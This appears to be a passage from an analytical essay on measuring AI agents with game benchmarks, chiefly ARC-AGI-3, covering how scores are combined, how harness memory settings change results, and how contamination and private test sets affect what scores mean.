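The new version has a problem much like AI GameStore's floor. On the curve, only an infinitely able model would be expected to score exactly 100%, so Epoch lowers perfect scores to 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to 44 points above it. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

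Ho and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Item response theory normally works with individual questions, but they used the average score on each benchmark because many developers publish nothing more detailed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even with the same questions and answers.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, cautions that an average score and an estimated ability are different concepts of capability. An average score is the share of tasks done, while an estimated ability is defined only within a particular statistical model, so its meaning depends on whether that model fits the data.

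This model may suit games less well than exam questions. Its formula needs scores between 0% and 100%, but many games have no maximum score. A designer could use the share of levels completed, or treat each level as a separate pass-or-fail item. But the basic version of the model assumes that, for an agent of a given ability, results on different items are independent. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that gets stuck on level three never reaches level four, so it fails all the later levels too.

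### When one number is enough

A single ability fits the data when agents that do better on one kind of test generally do better on the others. This is largely true of recent language models. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Ho and colleagues found that one ability per model accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

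Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different overall ability. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 at almost everything, so a list that includes both will show high correlations even if models of the same generation have quite different strengths. The index is therefore more convincing as a measure of progress over several years than as a way to choose between the two best current models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number misses. The weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captured the variation between models accounted for about half of it, and BALROG contributed to that sum about as much as the tests of science and mathematics did. A second, weaker pattern separated models that were good at acting in software from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude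 models were at the software end. High scores on OSWorld and on a test built around the factory game *Factorio* were part of this pattern, so a general index may be less reliable for interactive tests. The evidence for the second pattern is borderline. The analysis also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look simpler than they are.

Two models with similar total scores can differ on the tasks a user cares about. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a programmer who chose by the total would pick the model with the lower software score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Its eight-point lead over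 Astra makes such reversals less likely but does not rule them out.

The same check works for a set of games. Suppose agent C completes 80% of the levels in puzzle games and 20% in action games, and agent D does the opposite. With equal numbers of each kind, item response theory gives C and D the same ability and predicts 50% for both on every game. Every prediction is wrong by 30 points, with C doing better than predicted on every puzzle game and worse on every action game. If a single number were adequate, the errors would be small or unrelated to the kind of game. A designer who finds a pattern like this should publish a separate total for each kind.

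Item response theory can also model each agent as having several abilities, with weights for how much each game depends on each one. The usual form adds the weighted abilities, so a strong memory can make up for poor planning, which may be wrong for many games. In AI GameStore, models came close to the human median mostly on games that made heavy demands on one ability, and their scores dropped sharply as the number of abilities increased. This could be because an agent needs all of the abilities at once, but games that demand several abilities may also simply be harder.

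## Running the agent: interface, memory and tools

Every method of combining scores requires each score to belong to a definite agent. When a language model plays a game, the agent includes both the model and its harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, turns its reply into a move and determines what it can look back on at the next turn. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 hidden games with two harnesses, both at the highest reasoning setting. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 98.6% with the other.

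### Keys or commands

Agents can control a game at different levels of detail. To make a character jump, one agent may have to press the right key, while another may give a command such as "jump" that the harness translates into a key press. Luo and colleagues point out that these agents get different amounts of support, so anyone comparing them must track which work each agent does for itself.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of control on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including *Tetris*, *Minesweeper* and *Flappy Bird*. Of the 13 models, three used only a keyboard and mouse, five used only named commands, and five used each in turn, which made 18 pairings of model and interface. All the agents saw screenshots and could take up to 100 actions per task, one at a time.

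The main measure was progress, the share of the distance from the starting score to the target that an agent covered at its best moment. An agent that collects six of the ten coins it needs has made 60% progress. These are the results for the five models that played both ways:

| Model | Progress with keyboard and mouse | Progress with commands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 39.3% | +1.0 |
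| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 39.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 35.4% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.8% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.6% | −0.2 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. When the researchers ran the two lower-scoring Qwen models ten times with each interface, average progress typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points from run to run, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Seed-1.8 scores higher than Claude with a keyboard and mouse and lower with commands, but neither gap is large enough to rely on.

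The interface may still matter in other settings. GameWorld's commands were deliberately limited to single interactions, so an agent could not combine several decisions into one command. *Flappy Bird* has only one button, which leaves commands almost nothing to simplify. A harness that offered "walk to the exit" would do much more of the agent's work. The averages may also hide differences between kinds of game. With commands, Claude's progress on puzzles rose from 43.8% to 51.5%, while Seed's progress on platform games fell from 40.3% to 34.6%, but each of these figures is based on only 35 or 40 tasks.

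Some models had trouble using the interface. With commands, 8.3% of GLM-4.6V's replies were unusable, mostly because they contained no command that the software could carry out. For most of the other models, the figure was close to zero. Benchmarks handle such replies differently. GameWorld ignores the invalid action, while the code described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid. A model that often makes formatting mistakes would therefore lose more under GameWorld's rule, even if it understood the games equally well.

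Ouyang and colleagues also tested two postgraduate students in computer science, with the same limit of 100 clicks or key presses. The one who had never seen the games completed 55.3% of the tasks and made 64.1% progress on average. The other, who had studied the rules and practised the controls, completed 77.1% and made 82.6% progress. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 21.2% and made 41.9% progress.

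The agents' low completion rate suggests a real gap, at least for these models, which newer ones have since replaced. But each condition had only one person, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two students came from practice. Results from two computer science students also don't establish what a typical person would score.

### Pictures or descriptions

A harness can also describe the screen in words. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games for language models, compared agents that received only text with agents that also received a picture of the current screen. The text might describe a wall five steps ahead. Both kinds of agent received the last 16 observations.

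Adding a picture to the text the agent already received made some models play worse. GPT-4o's average fell from 32.3% to 22.6% and Llama 3.2 90B's from 27.3% to 21.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%. GPT-4o and Claude were almost level on text alone, but Claude was about 13 points ahead with pictures. Paglieri and colleagues thought that the extra visual input had confused the weaker models and that Claude may have benefited from its training on computer use. These models are now far out of date, so the result is useful mainly as evidence that an interface can change how models rank.

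The two averages probably cover different games, because one of the six, TextWorld, has no pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0% on TextWorld because Google's software wrongly rejected the prompts as unsafe. Its average rose from 21.0% on text to 25.8% with pictures. If the second average leaves out TextWorld, the matching text score for the other five games is 25.2%, and the pictures made almost no difference. The change of games is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's fall. GPT-4o would have had to score about 81% on TextWorld for its text average on the other five games to be as low as 22.6%.

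### Paused or running

Real-time play was one of the problems that led OpenAI to give up Universe. GameWorld normally avoids it by pausing the game while the model thinks, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. GameWorld also has a version that keeps running, and tests two Qwen models on it.

Average progress was slightly higher in the real-time games (32.9–34.0%) than in the paused games (30.6–31.4%), even though an agent playing in real time may hit an obstacle while it is still choosing a move. The researchers warn against comparing the two versions, because the real-time games lasted much longer. In the paused version, an action usually took between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions took 20–50 seconds of play. In real time, the larger model averaged 6.2 seconds per step with the keyboard and mouse, or more than ten minutes for 100 steps. Some games may offer more chances to make progress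 in ten minutes than in one, even to an agent that reacts badly.

A designer who wants to measure the effect of speed should therefore give the paused and real-time versions the same game time and number of actions. The right version to report depends on what the agent is for. Pausing tests whether it chooses sensible moves, while real-time play also tests whether it chooses them quickly enough to be useful.

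### What the agent can look back on

A language model normally keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the harness or the provider's software supplies it again. In a long game, the history soon becomes too long to include conveniently, so the harness has to leave some of it out.

Giving an agent more history does not always improve its performance. Ouyang and colleagues gave one Qwen model zero, one or two of its most recent turns, each with the screenshot, the model's reasoning and its action. When the model acted through commands, average progress went from 30.0% to 30.6%. When it used a keyboard and mouse, progress fell from 30.3% to 28.7%, while the time per step rose from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds. They suggested that a list of past commands is easier to interpret than a list of key presses and mouse movements. The changes are small compared with the variation between repeated runs,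 so they are weak evidence for this explanation, but they do show no large benefit from remembering one or two turns.

ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test of memory because an agent has to discover the rules on the early levels and combine them on later ones. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in how they preserve what the agent has worked out.

The Standard harness carries the model's visible reply forward to the next turn, but not the long private chain of thought that a reasoning model produces before replying. The instructions to the model in *ARC-AGI-3* include the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." If an agent presses a key and works out privately that the blue square is a switch, it will have that conclusion on the next turn only if it included it in its reply. Otherwise it has to work it out again from the record of the game.

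The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features supplied by a model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation becomes too long, the provider's software replaces it with a shorter version meant to keep the important parts (a process called compaction).

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

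| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

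The two figures in ARC Prize's summary, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result and come from different effort levels. At the same level, the Provider Adapter's advantage ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. It was also cheaper every time. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. This comparison includes public games.

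Changing the effort level shifted Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by about three with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observed that Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

That result is hard to explain by the loss of private reasoning alone. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or none to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have contributed a great deal. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps without private reasoning it reasoned more in the visible reply, and so kept more of its conclusions. ARC Prize has not tested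 this explanation, and with one run per setting, some of the difference may be chance.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had already argued in July that ARC Prize's official harness made its models look worse than they were. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol spent a long time reinterpreting the game before each move.

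The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 squares, so if each square takes one character, the limit leaves room for about 42 screens. Level six of vc33 alone takes about 50 actions, so the harness could have deleted the level's first screens before the agent finished it.

OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, the two features that the Provider Adapter later used for Astra. Sol's score roughly tripled, and it produced about a sixth as much output. The reported scores need some care, however, because they come from two sets of games:

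| Games | Official harness | OpenAI's two settings |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official test | 7.8% | not reported |
| The 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The tripling is the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, but it combines a change of settings with a change of games. The official figure almost certainly comes from the semi-private set, because *ARC-AGI-3* says that the official leaderboard will never include scores on public games. OpenAI also quotes an official score of 0.4% for GPT-5.5, which matches the semi-private result of 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

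The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* lost this distinction when it put Sol's 38.3% beside two results from ARC Prize's official test, Sol's 7.8% and the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus ran only at high effort because the testing window was short, whereas Sol ran at maximum effort. The 38.3% and the 30.2% come from different games, harnesses and effort levels, so comparing them cannot show which model was better.

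Researchers also can't correct for the games by assuming that one set is easier. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize later wrote in its testing policy that the public set is harder than the semi-private one. Sol's results with the official harness fit the April description.

OpenAI's comparison on the public games is more informative because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI published no separate score for either setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, about ten points more than Sol.

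### Harnesses built for the benchmark

OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products. Developers can also write a harness specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Such a harness can even contain the answers, and ARC Prize has released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build more general harnesses. The researchers developed them on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the other public games. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on all the public games with Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of the game tr87, Opus scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one developed at Duke University. In bp35, which people had also found unusually difficult, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

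The Duke result shows that Opus could handle the game's text format, since a model that could not make sense of the grid would hardly have reached 97.1% with any harness. ARC Prize also concluded that the performance of specially built harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example does not quite support this, because Tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, and their harness still carried over to it. The two results show that the harness helped enormously in one new game and not at all in another, so an average over both games would not describe its effect on either.

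Competition entries give a better idea of which features help. ARC Prize (2026) described the three best open-source entries submitted by the end of June. The winner, The Duck, came from Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally, and turns each game into a programming problem. The model receives the game's state as variables in a running Python session. It can look at the board as an image or text, or zoom in on part of it, and it writes and runs code before choosing an action.

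Much like ARC Prize's official harness, the Duck handles long games by deleting the oldest messages. It may lose less information, because variables the model created in a Python session can remain after the messages in which it created them are deleted. Tufa Labs reported that its improvements came from images and better models, and that hand-designed tools made the agent worse.

The second and third entries, Reki and forge, both used the model Gemma-4-31B, which received images of the board and output its next moves. Reki updated its notes about every ten steps and had built-in rules that directed exploratory clicks towards small, button-like objects in rare colours. Forge could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but this feature was switched off in its best run. The Duck and forge both suggest that elaborate additions can make a model perform worse, though neither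 developer appears to have tested this systematically.

More capable models can build such tools for themselves. ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, in which it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

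### Which conditions are fair?

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it gives every model the same small set of instructions and the same way to keep notes, which makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. It worries mainly that special harnesses measure how much human intelligence went into preparing for the benchmark. The people at its test centre arrived without training or advice, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage under similar conditions.

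OpenAI replies that people don't use its models without their normal memory. It trains the models to reason privately and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, both in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. Removing the reasoning handicaps a model in a way it was not trained for, so a low score may be weak evidence of how the model would perform at work.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's volunteers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who had to rely on short notes after every key press would probably have needed more actions too. On the other hand, the model is told what the Standard harness will keep. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and Astra's score of 62.7% shows that a model can do fairly well under this rule. The harness tests problem-solving and note-taking together, which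 is legitimate as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of problem-solving alone.

The same interface may also affect models unequally. A model that does most of its reasoning in private loses more than one that explains its reasoning in its visible replies. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the common format would have unintentionally put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

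In response to OpenAI, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that developers make for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He acknowledged that providers' settings will differ, which creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

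This line is sensible and settles the clearest cases. Compaction is allowed, while Reki's rules for finding buttons are not. The Duck is harder to place because its developers built it for the competition, but a Python session is a general tool that many programmers give to models every day. ARC Prize expected in April that the best general ideas from harnesses would move into the models' own software. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Because special help can become an ordinary setting in this way, Chollet's line has to be applied as of a particular date.

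ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both harnesses, which is better than choosing one. The Standard score helps readers compare models under common conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer can expect, though a customer who also gives the model tools may get a different result. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other, as people did when they shared Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web pointed out that Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's did not.

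### What a report must state

A reader needs enough information to tell whether two scores are comparable, and another researcher needs enough to repeat the run. A report should therefore state:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort;
- which games it played, and whether they were public;
- what it saw, how it acted and whether the game waited for it;
- what the harness kept between turns, and what happened when the history became too long;
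- which tools the agent had, who built the harness and which games they had seen;
- how the harness treated invalid replies and unfinished games;
- any limits on actions, time or money;
- the number of runs, the total cost and the date.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize publishes its test software, model settings and replays of the games, and calculates costs from public prices. It gives models no extra tools unless the settings list them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks count as incorrect if a model could not produce a full set of results. Under the policy, each score comes from a single run, so the differences of a point or two between Astra's Provider Adapter results may be due to chance.

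ARC Prize's policy says that no run on the semi-private games can cost more than $10,000, but each of the 12 Astra runs cost more than $17,000, at least 70% over the limit. A reader who relied on the policy would underestimate how much was spent on each run.

A usable summary of GPT-6 Astra's best result would include the test conditions along with the score. Astra scored 99.9% on 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in a single run in September 2026, which cost $18,817. It used high reasoning effort and played turn by turn through the Provider Adapter harness, with retained reasoning, compaction and no added tools.

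## Keeping the test unfamiliar to the agent

Even a complete report of a run leaves out what the model had learned beforehand. An agent that does well at a game nobody prepared it for has probably worked out how to play it, but the same score on a familiar game may only reflect the preparation. A game can become familiar in several ways that a designer has to guard against. The best known is contamination, where the training data includes test material or close copies of it.

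### Four kinds of familiarity

An agent can become familiar with a test game in several ways. In the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, for example, the player changes a symbol until it matches an object. An agent might know the winning key presses because its training data included a recording of them. Its developers might have let it practise on all 25 public games, which could also teach it habits that help elsewhere, such as trying every key once at the start. They might have trained it on a million computer-generated games with a coloured grid, a few keys and an unstated goal, so that it had seen many matching puzzles but never ls20. Or a person who knows the benchmark might have written advice into the harness, as Reki's developers did with their rule about clicking on small objects in rare colours.

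These kinds of preparation differ in how far they are likely to carry over to hidden games:

| Preparation | Hidden game much like the public ones | Hidden game of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised moves or answers | No help | No help |
| Practice on the public examples | Some help | Little help |
| Practice on many generated lookalikes | A lot of help | Some help, if the format is the same |
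| Advice from people who know the test | Often a lot of help | Depends on how general the advice is |

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of principles that apply more widely. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which comes from preparing for particular public games, from domain-specific overfitting, which comes from preparing for games in the benchmark's general style. A private set of games prevents models from memorising answers for as long as it stays private. It is a much weaker defence against training on similar games, because developers can make those knowing only the benchmark's style.

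### How many levels an agent needs

In 2018, before language-model agents, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well agents trained on some levels of a game could play new ones. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generated the levels, so the researchers could train each agent on a fixed number of them, from 100 to 16,000, and then test it on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and a small gap remained even at 16,000. The agent that did best on new levels had trained on a new level in every episode.

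Cobbe's group repeated the experiment in 2019 with Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost all the games. In some, they needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had practised.

Testing on hidden levels therefore identified agents that had learned only their training levels. But with enough practice, an agent could handle nearly any level the generator produced and still have learned only one game. A test of general ability has to hold back whole kinds of game, because holding back levels only tests whether an agent has learned a particular game. The numbers probably don't apply to current models, which start with a great deal of knowledge and may need far fewer examples.

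### Why ARC-AGI-3's private games differ in kind

ARC Prize had a similar problem with its earlier benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with his 2019 paper, consists of non-interactive puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. Official scores for both came from private puzzles, but these resembled the public ones.

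*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to exploit that resemblance. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. After the model has trained on millions of these, few of the private puzzles will be very different from one it has practised.

Some developers have openly trained their systems on generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC, the winner of that year's contest, made heavy use of them and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Another entry, CompressARC, started from random settings and learned only from the puzzle it was solving, so contamination could not have helped it. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. The gap between 24% and 4% doesn't show how much the generated puzzles helped,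 because the two systems differ in too many other ways.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize divided the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their providers' interfaces |
| Fully private | 55 | Scoring entries in the ARC Prize contest |

ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC Prize also gave the private games a wider range of mechanics and little overlap with the public games, and they require players to combine ideas in more complicated ways. An agent that has mastered every mechanic in the public games should therefore still have a lot to discover in the private ones.

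To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released the program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. This works because the games respond in the same way every time. Like a small version of Chollet's look-up table, the program replays stored moves without using any information from the screen. If a designer moved one wall, those moves might no longer work.

The public games are also becoming more familiar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports more than 1,000,000 plays of the benchmark. The foundation records every AI run along with the model's reasoning, and the replays of Opus 5's public games are freely available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A future model may well learn from such records even if its developers never meant to train it on them.

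Making the private games different from the public ones makes overfitting harder to measure. If the two sets were alike, a model's drop in score from the public games to the private ones would be a rough measure of overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on ARC Prize's official test than on the public games, but because the two sets differ by design, the drop may have nothing to do with familiarity.

The private games also share the public games' format, so a developer can generate any number of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize tries to discount gains from such training and can refuse to test a harness built for the benchmark, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

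### Looking for signs in the agent's reasoning

An agent's reasoning sometimes reveals that it already knew something about the test. ARC Prize found an example when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC puzzles. The model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers from 0 to 9, which ARC's own software displays as colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The instructions to Gemini mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

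Gemini had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code somewhere. A model that picked two different colours at random from ten would get both right about once in 90 attempts. Gemini's answers also don't match two other common colour codes. On electrical resistors, 3 is orange and 6 is blue, and in the standard code for text terminals they are yellow and cyan.

Gemini could have learned the colour code without practising on any puzzles, though. The puzzles have been public since 2019, along with software that displays them, and people have discussed them in papers and online forums. A model trained on a large part of the web would probably pick up the colours from these sources. Google may also have trained Gemini on ARC's public training puzzles, which ARC Prize provides for people to learn from, or on lookalikes that Google generated. The quoted phrase is consistent with all of these explanations.

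ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, and that familiarity was now helping AI systems with the older puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this familiarity was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it helped. The evidence that the data was well represented is strong, but knowing the colour code is not enough to solve a puzzle. Replacing the numbers with arbitrary letters would test more directly whether familiarity helps. The underlying puzzles would stay the same, so a large fall in a model's score would suggest that it relied on the familiar format.

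An agent's reasoning can also be evidence against memorisation. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, James describes a text adventure he wrote to test AI agents. The player must fit a handle to a crank and use it to turn a room until its two openings line up with the neighbouring doorways. He had published a description of this puzzle in April 2026, so the training data of later models could include it.

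James reports in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 was the first model to finish the adventure with his harness. It first guessed that the crank turned a different room, and walked over to check. When nothing had changed there, it guessed that the crank opened a lock. An agent that remembered the description would be unlikely to have started with two wrong guesses. But James had adjusted the harness the night before, and an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had already worked out the rotating room in two of three attempts, so the result doesn't show how much better Opus 5 was.

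### Claude Opus 5 as a test of transfer

Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 raised the question of how familiar the test was to the model. In July 2026 it scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, about 20 times the 1.5% scored by its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It also finished five public games that no model had finished before. GPT-6 Astra has since scored much higher, but Opus 5 is the more useful case because an independent researcher compared its gain with results on another private set of games.

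ARC Prize credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize later described Astra as turning games into logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. This behaviour could come from better general reasoning or from practice on many games that reward this approach.

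Anthropic has not explained the gain. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have targeted the skills and puzzle formats that ARC-AGI-3 uses, since Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the benchmark became public. Annotators could have marked useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning could have rewarded exploration and the discovery of rules. This is speculation about what Anthropic could have done. The difference in timing is also less clear-cut, because ARC Prize had already shown the format in a July 2025 preview.

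The comparison came from Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, the private set of puzzle games that uses ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern would fit training on data from the same genre, although Witness could not show what data Anthropic had used.

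An agent that states a game's hidden rules before its first move was probably already familiar with them, since it cannot discover them without trying anything. But the familiarity need not come from special training, because many ordinary puzzle games use the same mechanics and the model may have read about them. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, similarly replied that a conventional puzzle may not test novelty.

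Kamradt also argued that the lower score on the unusual game could be a one-off. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. If a new model has an 80% chance of beating the old one on any given game, it will still fail to beat it on about two games in ten. A single lower score is therefore weak evidence for the theory, even when it comes on the kind of game where the theory predicts one.

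The difference between the two overall gains is more informative but hard to interpret. The same improvement in ability can produce very different gains on different tests, as with the two benchmarks in Epoch AI's index that had different slopes. Witness's headline score covers only the early levels of each game. If these are fairly easy, Opus 4.8 may already have done well on them, leaving less room for improvement. The Decoder did not report Opus 4.8's score on Witness, so its readers cannot check this.

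This problem affects the order of the models less. The Decoder, citing ARC Prize, reported that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, well behind Opus 5. On Witness, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were statistically tied. This suggests that some of Opus 5's advantage is specific to ARC-AGI-3 and similar games. However, a statistical tie does not rule out a small real lead, and The Decoder did not report the conditions under which the Fable-class models played.

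Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones. He expected developers to focus most of their training on ARC-AGI-3 first, because it is the main target for this kind of reasoning. He then expected models to handle a wider range of puzzles as researchers added more unusual cases. He thought coding had developed in a similar way, from simple benchmarks to today's programming agents.

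The two sides are closer than they first appeared, because both accept that Opus 5 improved on games outside ARC-AGI-3 and neither has evidence of what was in Opus 5's training data. The results are still a good reason not to treat a twentyfold rise in score on one benchmark as a twentyfold rise in general ability.

A better test would use several private sets of games chosen before the model came out, with the games sorted by how closely they resemble ARC-AGI-3. If training on similar games caused the improvement over the previous model, the improvement should shrink as the resemblance decreases. If better general reasoning caused it, the improvement should depend mainly on how much reasoning each game requires. Researchers would need many games at each level of resemblance, and several runs of each game, to tell these patterns apart.

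### Private from whom?

A private set such as Witness is useful only if its games stay private, but testing a commercial model on them sends every screen to the provider, whose computers run the model. This is why ARC Prize calls 55 of its games "semi-private". It ran Astra on these games 12 times and sent their screens to OpenAI each time. It keeps the fully private games for its contest and shares them with very few partners, so the leading commercial models are tested on the semi-private games.

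The risk depends largely on what data the provider keeps. In June 2026, Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 required data retention, which would have covered any test questions sent to the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions.

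ARC Prize's refusal protected the private set but left the public without a verified score for one of the strongest models of the time. ARC Prize could not have checked how Anthropic used the data afterwards. A company can have good reasons to keep records, such as detecting misuse, and it can keep a question without training on it. But once a set leaks, the designer has to write new games, and ARC-AGI-3's were expensive to make.

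Some designers also hide what the test is about. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* tests whether a model can find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI doesn't disclose which game, so it is harder for developers to prepare for the test. The game is still familiar to the model, which will have read a lot about any well-known game. The model's provider also receives each position as text, and anybody who looked at the requests could probably recognise the game.

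Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outside researchers can recalculate the human baselines for ARC-AGI-3's public games, but not for the games behind the official scores. They also cannot inspect those games for unclear rules or scoring mistakes, so they have to trust ARC Prize, much as ARC Prize has to trust the providers.

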